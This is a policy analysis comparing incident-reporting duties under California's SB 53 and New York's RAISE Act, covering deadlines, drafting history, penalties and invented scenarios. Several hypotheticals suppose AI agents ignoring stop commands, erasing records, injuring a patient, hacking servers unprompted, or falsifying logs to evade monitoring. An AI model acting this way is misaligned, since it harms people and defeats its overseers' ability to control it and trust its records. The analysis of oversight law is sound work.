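A report needs only four pieces of information, according to the text of section 22757.13 on the legal research site Counsel Stack:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

SB 53 requires a report to include fewer items than any form in Longpre and colleagues' survey of AI reporting systems. The required items don't include the model's name, the number of people hurt, the cause, or what the developer has done since. Cal OES can probably ask for more, because the statute lists what its reporting mechanism must include and doesn't rule out further questions.

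The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, however long ago it happened. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must also alert an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written the day before the Assembly passed the bill, explains that a developer that has alerted law enforcement still has 15 days to report to Cal OES. The statute's wording might suggest that an urgent warning replaces the ordinary report, because it makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule.

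The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so except in cases of deception, somebody must already have been harmed. The rule can therefore help prevent further injuries, but usually not the first. The committee's example, in which a developer detects that its model helped to develop a bioweapon and immediately notifies law enforcement, fits the text poorly. If nobody has released the weapon yet, it is hard to see what harm has resulted, and the duty may not apply, although most companies would call the police anyway.

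A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report, but SB 53 doesn't require one. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That rule would cover a deliberately misleading report, but it probably would not require a developer to correct an honest report that later turned out to be wrong.

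SB 53 also encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their less powerful models, but it does not extend this encouragement to other kinds of events. Unlike the voluntary channel that Gailmard and colleagues proposed, it does not specifically invite developers to report near misses, even those involving their most powerful models.

### An invented case: stolen model weights

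The following case shows when the duties begin. Redfern is an imaginary company with a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Treatment under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Intruders copy the model's weights | Not a critical safety incident, because nobody is hurt |
| 9 March | Redfern's security staff discover the theft | Still not a critical safety incident; no deadline starts |
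| 20 April | The thieves use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured | The theft has now resulted in bodily injury and becomes a critical safety incident, but Redfern doesn't know |
| 4 May, 10 a.m. | Police tell Redfern about the injury and show that the attackers used its model | The 15 days start; if the attack still endangers patients' lives, so do the 24 hours |
| 5 May, 10 a.m. | The attack is still going on | Redfern must have alerted an appropriate authority by now |
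| 19 May | Redfern finishes its report | Last day to report to Cal OES |
| 2 June | Redfern learns of a second injured patient | It may amend its report but need not |

For the eight weeks from 9 March to 4 May, Redfern knows that criminals have its model but has no duty under SB 53's reporting rules to tell the state. The value of the weights doesn't make the theft reportable either. They might be worth more than $1 billion, and property can be intangible, but catastrophic harm has to come from something the model does, and this loss came from what the thieves did.

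Redfern could still have a duty to report under its own safety framework. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and they must comply with it. If Redfern promises in its framework to notify the government of any theft, keeping quiet would violate SB 53 even though the incident rules don't apply. A company that hadn't made that promise could wait to report the theft.

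The case is simpler than a real one might be, because the police tell Redfern everything at once. Suppose its staff had read about the hospital attack on 24 April and found signs on 28 April that the attackers might have used Redfern's model. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so it is unclear whether a strong suspicion starts the 15-day reporting period or whether Redfern may wait until it is sure.

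SB 53 also sets no general standard for how thoroughly a developer must look for critical safety incidents, despite the Working Group's advice on monitoring. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify these incidents, but they write the frameworks themselves.

A rule that requires reports only after an injury is particularly ill-suited to the theft of model weights. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer can see the theft but often can't see the harm that follows, because it occurs outside the developer's systems. They argue that developers should report before any harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. International health rules already work this way for a few diseases. Countries must notify the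 World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

Gomez and colleagues tested their own reporting criteria on ten incidents and variations of them. They did not run the same test on SB 53, so their criticism of the law is based on its wording. The wording on weight theft is clear enough to support that criticism.

The best argument for the injury requirement is that "unauthorized access" is very broad. Without the requirement, a developer might have to report an employee who opened the wrong folder. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring reports of only confirmed theft, so the argument supports a narrower trigger better than it supports waiting for someone to get hurt.

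The limits of the definition have already become a political issue. Wiener called it a mistake that the law did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a November announcement, lists expanded incident reporting among its proposals.

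### Who reads the reports

Developers and members of the public use the same online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page places under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public, so the law does not require it to read any report from a member of the public.

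This discretion protects a small office from being overwhelmed by complaints about chatbots, which was one of the Working Group's worries. But it also lets Cal OES ignore outside reports, which matter most when a developer has failed to report. Outsiders also have to explain why the incident qualifies. A doctor who treats a victim of the attack in Redfern's case would know about the injury but probably not that the attackers used a stolen frontier model.

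Even the mandatory review may have little effect. SB 53 sets no deadline for it and doesn't require Cal OES to reply to the developer. The reporting section also doesn't give Cal OES power to demand documents, inspect the company or order it to fix the problem.

Much therefore depends on how Cal OES chooses to work. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer, Cuéllar and others, 2026) lists the sorting of incident information among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

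Cal OES or the Attorney General may, but don't have to, send an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. In Redfern's case, they could send the report to federal investigators or a state health agency.

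The list of recipients does not include other AI developers or other states. If Redfern's report revealed a weakness in security software that its competitors also used, SB 53 would not specifically authorise Cal OES to send those competitors even the anonymised findings that the Working Group had wanted agencies to share. The list also gives Cal OES no direct way to send the report to New York's regulator.

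### What the public can learn

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The legislature said the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an ongoing attack, but a weaker reason to exempt the whole report, including the date, with no time limit.

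The news site CalMatters noted that even the copies lawmakers and the governor receive may have redactions to protect what companies call trade secrets. Developers can publish their own accounts of an incident, but the reporting rules don't require them to.

SB 53 keeps reports from the public, which should make companies somewhat more willing to report, but it doesn't promise that the state won't use a report against the company that filed it. The Attorney General can have access to the reports and can also sue. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA has much stronger protection. SB 53 is closer to the accountability systems that Wei and Heim described, although most of the accountability happens out of public view.

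A developer that voluntarily reported a near miss might not get this confidentiality, because the exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents and a near miss usually isn't one. Some other exemption might apply, but the uncertainty gives a cautious lawyer another reason to advise against reporting it.

The public's main source of information will be an annual Cal OES report, with its contents "anonymized and aggregated". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. The reporting section requires Cal OES only to send the report to the legislature and the governor, but the Assembly committee expected Cal OES to publish it.

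The report will not identify the developers, and as CalMatters pointed out, the public will not learn which models were involved. The report will also cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so an incident reported by a member of the public won't be counted if nobody at Cal OES reads the submission.

Few companies train frontier models, which makes anonymity difficult. If Cal OES reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any useful description might reveal the company. To avoid that, the office may have to say so little that lawmakers can't learn much from its report. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that the models had caused no serious harm, that developers had seen worrying events that fell outside the definition, or that they had failed to report incidents.

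### Penalties for failing to report

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the same maximum for failing to send or publish other required documents, making prohibited false statements, or violating the developer's own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

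All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model but had only $400 million in revenue would break the law by hiding an incident, but would face no fine under this section. It might still report the incident because its investors or customers would expect it to, or because it feared that an employee would tell the Attorney General.

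The fines are small for the companies that can receive them. A large frontier developer must have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The total could grow if a court treated each day of delay as a separate violation, but SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations. A company might expect to lose much more from news of a serious incident, although the confidentiality rules reduce that concern.

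A bigger difficulty is that the Attorney General has to find out that a report is missing. CalMatters reported that before the law took effect, when reporting was voluntary, only three of 13 companies in a study by Bommasani's group at Stanford regularly reported incidents. Bommasani told the site that SB 53's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they receive.

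### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. Internal use might include having an unreleased model write the company's code or run its experiments. The Assembly committee considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release, while published transparency reports cover only released models.

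These summaries are separate from incident reports. They cover what could go wrong, so a developer must send them even if nothing has happened. They are due every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that the developer chooses and sends to Cal OES in writing. SB 53 doesn't specify what makes a schedule reasonable.

Each large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that stopped making the assessments it had promised would violate its own framework, even if it then had nothing to send under the duty to summarize "any assessment". Developers can still decide how much detail to put in a summary, because SB 53 doesn't require them to hand over the full assessment.

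Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are also exempt from public records requests. Unlike incident reports, the summaries come with no express duty for Cal OES to review them, aren't mentioned in the clause on passing reports to lawmakers and other agencies, and don't have to be covered in the annual report. Under these rules, a summary containing a warning of serious danger could go no further than a few officials.

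The same problem can appear first in a summary and later in an incident report. Suppose Redfern concludes in an April assessment that its internal coding agent could probably evade monitoring and cause a catastrophe. That conclusion belongs in the next summary. If the agent then falsifies its logs during ordinary work in May, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, Redfern must file an incident report within 15 days of discovering the falsification. The report must state that the incident involved internal use.

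## How did California's reporting channel change during drafting?

SB 53 had no incident-reporting channel until July 2025, when Wiener added a broad one. Over the next two months, legislators narrowed what developers had to report. The July texts would have required a developer to report any theft of its model weights, but by 5 September the duty covered only thefts that led to death or injury. Legislators also changed the recipient of reports from the Attorney General to Cal OES, but kept the 15-day deadline.

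PRIA's *California SB 53*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, lists ten versions of the bill, from 7 January to 29 September 2025. The main changes to incident reporting came in the versions of 8 July, 17 July and 5 September.

### The bill before July

The January version of SB 53 only declared an intention to legislate. According to the California Legislature's summary of that version, legislators planned safeguards for frontier models that might include the Working Group's findings. The group had not yet released its draft report.

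From February to May, the bill protected employees who warned the Attorney General or federal authorities about a "critical risk", an early version of "catastrophic risk" with the same $1 billion damage threshold but a casualty threshold of more than 100 people. The bill did not require companies to report incidents to the state or create a channel for the public to report them.

The Senate passed that version by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. The unanimous vote is not evidence of support for incident reporting, although Assembly staff listed it at the top of their September analysis. Senators voted 29 to 8 for the final text on 13 September.

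### What Wiener and the committee added in July

Senator Scott Wiener added the reporting channel on 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group's final report. The next day he said in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. His examples of reportable incidents were weapons threats enabled by a model, major cyberattacks and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave another example, the theft of sensitive technical details.

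The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 16 July, and Wiener agreed to a long list of amendments, which appeared in the next day's version. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the new wording. Several amendments affected incident reporting:

- Developers would have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
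- The casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 people to more than 50.
- Only developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue would have to report.
- Incident reports became exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General would publish an anonymised summary each year.
- A fifth kind of incident joined the list: a model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time.

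The fifth kind of incident would have changed the channel's purpose the most. Developers already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test whether new models reach them. The committee quoted OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which would cross the company's "high risk threshold". Under the July text, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the Attorney General once a model first crossed that threshold, so the state would have received a warning before anyone misused the model.

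Under this rule, each developer wrote its own thresholds, so a company could have avoided reports by setting them high or defining them vaguely. Legislators had dropped this kind of incident by 5 September. The state may still learn from a developer's transparency report or its summaries of internal risks that a model has crossed a threshold, but later and in less detail.

### The versions compared

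The table leaves out the versions before July, which had no reporting channel. It combines the 5 September text and the enacted law because legislators made no further amendments.

| | 8 July | 17 July | 5 September and enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives reports** | Attorney General | Attorney General; also the police or another authority if danger is imminent | Cal OES; also the police or another authority if danger is imminent |
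| **Deadline** | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| **Scale of a catastrophic risk** | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50, or over $1 billion | Over 50, or over $1 billion |
| **Who must report** | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if annual revenue exceeds $100 million | All developers above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue |
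| **Which models** | Any of the developer's foundation models | Any of its foundation models | Its frontier models only |
| **Can the public report?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Weight theft or tampering** | Always reportable | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| **Catastrophic harm** | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | The same | The same, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
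| **Loss of control** | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| **Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test for this** | Always reportable | Always reportable | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| **First reaching a danger threshold** | Not listed | Reportable | Not listed |

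### When theft and loss of control came to require injury

The injury requirements entered the bill between 17 July and 5 September, most likely on 5 September, when legislators rewrote the reporting section on the Assembly floor. The 2 September version is a less likely source, because its official summary still lists the Attorney General as the recipient of reports, and the main change it shows is the removal of a duty to hire outside auditors.

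In the invented Redfern case, staff discover the theft on 9 March. Either July text would have required the company to report it by 24 March. The enacted law gives the company until 19 May, eight weeks later.

The July texts required developers to report a loss of control that caused property damage, but the enacted law does not. For example, if an AI agent ignored a command to stop and erased a company's customer records, and this counted as a loss of control, the developer would have had to report it under the July texts. Under the enacted law it would not, because nobody was hurt. The July wording was arguably too broad, since it set no minimum loss and damage worth a few dollars could have qualified. Legislators could have fixed this by setting a minimum amount instead of removing property damage.

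The July texts made weight theft reportable even if it caused no harm, while the September text made it reportable only if it caused death or bodily injury. The property-damage test for theft that Gomez and colleagues quote comes from the whistleblower rules, not from the reporting duty. It resembles the July wording on loss of control, so it could be a leftover from an earlier draft. Committee staff did not explain why the act has two definitions.

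The deception provision changed less, but the change gave developers more discretion. The later text required them to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the July texts had not required.

Legislators had little time to debate these changes in public. The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 11 September, and the Assembly passed it the next day. In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that the bill had come back because of substantial floor amendments. She allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

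### What the trade groups asked for

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", including by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This is good evidence that legislators added the injury requirements in response to opponents, but it doesn't show which opponent asked for them or whether anyone proposed that exact wording.

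The most detailed requests came from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and several technology trade groups, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Their July letter asked the state to "focus on actual risks and harms" and to remove vague reporting triggers. They did not specifically ask legislators to exempt thefts of model weights that hurt nobody. They may have asked privately, but these letters don't prove it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that the law was weakened after the technology industry lobbied.

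The trade groups were more specific about catastrophic risk, and the September text closely matches their requests. Under the July text, a catastrophic risk could involve a model that only assisted in a cyberattack, or that committed a serious crime with "limited human intervention". The groups objected that ordinary software could also help with such acts. By September, a cyberattack or crime counted only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar attack that criminals directed themselves, with a model as their assistant, would therefore probably have counted in July but not under the enacted law.

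They also called the July definition contradictory and said it greatly expanded the bill, because it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted law covers only a single incident. Gomez and colleagues later criticised SB 53 for having no rule for adding up related harms, a gap the earlier wording might have partly filled. For example, a state investigator could have argued that 20 linked attacks by the same group were one course of conduct. The total harm would still have had to pass the catastrophic threshold, so the wording would not have helped with small harms that together fell below it.

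Two exclusions the groups suggested also became law in some form. Risks from information publicly available elsewhere no longer count, and neither does harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The close match suggests that the letter influenced the definition, although the committee did not trace each change to a particular request.

CalChamber and other opponents asked for more flexibility in the 15-day deadline because a company may not know all the facts by then. Legislators kept the deadline but let developers amend a report later, which partly addressed the concern. The groups repeated their complaint in September, so they apparently thought the change was not enough.

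They also asked legislators to clarify that a developer isn't responsible for reporting incidents involving models that unrelated companies have substantially modified, arguing that the original developer may have no control over the system involved. This concern is reasonable for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer may never see how people use them. The enacted law reduces the burden by requiring a report only after the developer discovers an incident, but it contains no general exemption for modified models.

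Chamber of Progress, another industry association, opposed the bill outright. It argued that the risk of a model evading human control was too abstract and that companies could face investigation over what a model might do. Legislators kept evasion of control in the definition of catastrophic risk. In its letter, the association also objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was not in the 8 July text under discussion.

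### What supporters asked for

The bill's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In a letter supporting the July version, the Secure AI Project and its allies welcomed a "tightly defined set" of incidents that developers must report, along with optional reports from the public. The Senate's floor analysts reprinted the letter in September without updating it, so it still referred to reports to the Attorney General. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the sponsors thought about the injury requirements.

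Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's September list of supporters. In its letter, the company endorsed the 15-day reports and the confidential summaries of internal risks. It argued that without legal requirements, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws but did not want to wait for Congress. The letter contains no request to change the incident definitions.

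### Where the rules became stricter

Some of the September changes went against companies' interests. Under the 17 July text, a company with $80 million in revenue would have had no duty to report incidents, even if it had trained a frontier model. The September text extended the duty to every frontier developer. The trade groups overlooked this when they complained that the bill applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

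The wider duty came with weaker enforcement for medium-sized companies. A developer with $300 million in revenue could have been penalized for hiding an incident under the July text, but the enacted law's penalties don't apply to companies that size.

For the largest companies, the effect on penalties was mixed. The 17 July version set different maximum fines according to what the company knew and how much danger it created:

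- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no serious danger, with no fine for a first violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of a notice;
- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation without serious danger, or an unknowing one with it;
- up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created serious danger, and up to $10 million for later ones.

The enacted law replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the penalty depending on severity. For a company that repeatedly and knowingly hides dangerous incidents, the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is how the Assembly's floor analysts summarised the change. But for a company that files a harmless report late by mistake, the maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and the 30-day grace period disappeared. The trade groups, which had asked for 60 days to correct violations,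 complained in September that the bill allowed a $1 million fine for a "paperwork error", although a court would probably impose much less for one.

### Why Cal OES replaced the Attorney General

The committee did not explain why Cal OES became the recipient. In July it had asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat, and answered by suggesting that the police be brought in within 24 hours. In September it made the same argument about Cal OES, that the police could respond faster, so the need for speed doesn't explain why Cal OES was chosen.

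Cost is another possible reason, but the estimates don't clearly favour Cal OES. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to review reports, investigate and enforce the law. It said it could not do the work without extra money. The estimate for Cal OES was also potentially in the low millions a year, plus setup costs. Cal OES already ran the state's cybersecurity centre, which coordinates information sharing, so it had some relevant experience.

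After the change, companies report to an office that doesn't sue them, much as pilots report to NASA. The committee's analyses contain no sign that legislators had the aviation system in mind, and they did not copy its limits on using reports to punish people.

### How much came from the Working Group?

The Working Group's influence is best documented for the decision to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from the public. The group recommended this combination in June, Wiener credited its report in July, and the committee quoted the relevant passage when it explained the new channel. Wiener had already proposed incident reporting itself in his vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General.

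The committee added the annual summary and the power to share reports within government after worrying that only the Attorney General would see the reports and other decision-makers would miss serious risks. It quoted the group's argument that combining information from many incidents helps government and industry learn. The quoted passage lists near misses among the things that incident reporting systems reveal in other fields. Legislators kept the summary but later removed most of the harmless events it could have covered.

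The bill already contained the figures of 100 casualties and $1 billion in February, before the Working Group released its draft in March, and the group never recommended any figures. The committee gave no reason for lowering the first figure to 50. The 24-hour rule came from a comparison with New York's RAISE Act, which then required reports within 72 hours. The committee asked whether California's 15 days were too slow for an emergency.

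The revenue threshold is a more doubtful case. The committee justified it by citing the group's warning that computing power alone is a poor way to choose which developers to regulate. But the group had also advised against general measures of company size, which include revenue. The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic published on 7 July.

The four kinds of incident fit the group's advice to start with a narrow definition, but its report doesn't list them. The committee quoted the group's warning that capable AI systems might deceive people to get around oversight, but it did so to support disclosure of risks from internal use, not to explain why deception should be a reportable incident. The group may have influenced the deception part of the definition, but the only link is that the two are similar.

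Citing the group was also politically useful to all sides. Its report endorsed no bill, as Wiener and the sponsors acknowledged, and CalChamber quoted it to argue for changes. A citation is therefore weaker evidence of the group's influence than a specific recommendation followed by a matching amendment.

The committee became more cautious about the connection. In July it wrote that legislators had integrated "many aspects" of the group's report into the bill, but in September it wrote that the bill incorporated "some" of the recommendations. Legislators also revised the findings at the start of the bill, replacing "adverse event reporting systems", the Working Group's term, in the July text with "incident reporting systems" in the enacted law.

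## How does New York's RAISE Act differ on incident reporting?

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers to report the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, but within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Reports will go to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) that can write rules and charge large developers for its costs.

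The bill New York's legislature first passed would have required reports of more events, including some that had hurt nobody but showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. Governor Hochul negotiated a narrower version in December 2025 and signed it on 27 March 2026. The signed version kept the short deadline but dropped many of the reports that would have been most useful as early warnings.

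### The bill of June 2025

The original reporting duty used two definitions, one of which was "critical harm". This meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

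In AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the bill, a "safety incident" was either a known critical harm or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four kinds, almost the same as in SB 1047, were autonomous behaviour that no user requested, theft or escape of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use of a model.

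The link to critical harm was meant to exclude trivial events. An employee opening a folder of model weights by mistake would be poor evidence that mass casualties had become more likely. If a criminal group copied those weights, the developer would probably have had to report the theft at once. New York's legislators therefore excluded trivial cases without requiring that somebody be hurt first, which SB 53 does require.

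The bill would arguably also have covered the jailbreak that yields expert instructions for a chemical weapon, as a critical failure of controls, even if nobody had used the instructions.

However, the bill didn't say how much the risk had to increase, or compared with what. It also had no exemption for deliberate tests. If engineers tested whether a model would disobey them, and it did, the company might have had to report the result. A cautious company could have sent the state many test findings, while a less cautious one could have decided that almost nothing demonstrated a higher risk.

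Large developers would have had to report incidents to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours. The maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a company to comply. The law firm Alston & Bird called these reporting duties "significantly stricter" than California's.

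The bill specified much less than SB 53 about what would happen to a report after it arrived. It didn't require either office to review reports or summarise them each year, and it created no channel for the public to report incidents. It also didn't specifically exempt reports from public records requests, so officials would have had to rely on general exemptions to keep a report secret.

### The December 2025 deal

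Hochul signed the June text unchanged on 19 December, after legislators had agreed to replace it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo she issued with her signature. It describes three changes to incident reporting:

- Developers would report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred.
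- A new state office would receive the reports.
- If an unaffiliated company had modified the model, the original developer's report could describe the limits of what it knew.

The memo mentions only a "determination" as the start of the 72 hours, so a company could delay the deadline by delaying its conclusion. But on the same day, the bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that developers would have to report whenever they reasonably believed an incident had occurred. The final law has both triggers, so either the memo was an incomplete summary or the sponsors got the reasonable-belief trigger added during the final drafting.

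The amendment's reporting rules omit the sentence about modified models. This probably matters little, because a developer can still describe the limits of its knowledge. Trade groups in California had worried about the same problem.

The deal also cut the maximum fines by 90% from the June figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the same Davis Wright Tremaine article, Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, which is California's maximum.

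Read literally, the June text took effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law. On 27 March, Hochul signed the amendment that postponed the start to 2027, so on that reading the stricter rules applied for about a week.

### What California's definition removed and added

The amendment replaced "safety incident" with "critical safety incident" and adopted SB 53's definition of that term. The definition covers catastrophic harm, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if either injures someone. The hypothetical events below illustrate the effect of the change.

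| Event | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals copy a model's weights but hurt nobody | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
| A jailbreak reliably gives expert help with a chemical weapon, but nobody uses it | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
| An agent, without being asked, openly breaks into another company's servers; it hurts nobody and does little damage | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable |
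| During ordinary work, a model falsifies its developer's logs to avoid monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably reportable | Reportable |
| The model does the same in a test designed to elicit it | Possibly reportable | Not reportable |
| Developers lose control of an agent and it injures one person, with no sign of a wider danger | Probably not reportable | Reportable |

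The first three rows describe hazards and near misses, which other industries have found to be far more common than serious harm. Without reports of them, DIGIT will usually learn of a danger only after it has injured someone.

New York also dropped some coverage of harm that builds up over several events. The June bill did not require all the deaths or damage in a critical harm to come from one incident. The final law does, so Gomez and colleagues' objection to SB 53 now applies to the RAISE Act too.

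The final law also dropped a rule on distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model to get similar abilities at lower cost. The June bill counted a distilled version of a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Without that rule, an accident with a distilled version of a developer's best model may fall outside the law if that version stays below 10^26 operations.

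The replacement improved some things. It makes clear that a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable, and it clearly exempts tests. It also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to more than 50 and added evading human control to the listed routes to catastrophe.

The final law also requires more companies to report. The June bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that spent $60 million training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would not have had to report under that bill, but it does under the final law.

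These gains matter, but most concern rare events or small companies. The reports no longer required would have covered the largest developers and the period when the state could still have prevented harm. The June wording needed a clearer test of increased risk and an exemption for evaluations, but legislators could have added both and kept the rest.

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0 that would bring the idea back. It would require companies to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years.

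### What starts the 72 hours

Under the final text published by the New York State Senate, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has.

Under the RAISE Act, a determination is the company's own conclusion, but the reasonable-belief test depends on what the company knew, regardless of what it had concluded. The company therefore can't delay the reporting deadline by leaving an internal investigation open. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering," which leaves companies more room to wait until they are certain.

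The law joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify that the earlier one counts, so a company might argue that it can choose the later one. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the reasonable-belief test almost pointless, and DIGIT could settle the question sooner with a rule. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's. A customer support worker might read about an injury days before anyone on the safety team does.

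The reasonable belief that starts the 72-hour reporting period must be that an incident has already occurred. Strong evidence that a model is about to hurt someone is not enough, and neither is a theft of weights that has not yet led to an injury.

The RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger as SB 53. A developer that has alerted the police under this rule must still report to the new office within 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. A report contains the same four items in both states, and a developer may amend it later.

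### One incident under both laws

Suppose Redfern, the imaginary developer from earlier, supplies an agent that a New York hospital uses to manage medication orders. The hospital shuts the agent off as soon as it goes wrong, so there is no continuing danger. Neither law defines "loss of control", but this example assumes it includes ignoring a command to stop.

| Date in 2027 | Event | New York | California |
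|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | The agent ignores a command to stop and doubles a dose, injuring a patient; the hospital tells Redfern only that the agent malfunctioned | No deadline starts | No deadline starts |
| Tuesday 2 February, 2 p.m. | The hospital sends Redfern logs of the ignored command and describes the injury | The 72 hours start, because these facts support a reasonable belief | The 15 days start if this counts as discovery |
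| Friday 5 February, 2 p.m. | Redfern's engineers are still investigating | Report due | No report due yet |
| Monday 8 February | The engineers conclude that the agent was out of control | Redfern is late if it hasn't reported | The 15 days start now at the latest |
| Wednesday 17 February | | | Report due, counting from 2 February |
| Tuesday 23 February | | | Report due, counting from 8 February |

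New York's report is due 12 to 18 days before California's. Much of that difference comes from the 72-hour limit, but the reasonable-belief test also makes the deadline earlier. If the 72 hours started only once Redfern had determined that an incident occurred, it could have waited until 11 February to report.

If the agent had still been changing doses on 2 February, both states would have required Redfern to alert an appropriate authority by 2 p.m. the next day.

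### Who can see a report

DIGIT must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public, as in California. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a news blog article, quotes DFS as saying that the public can report incidents once the law takes effect.

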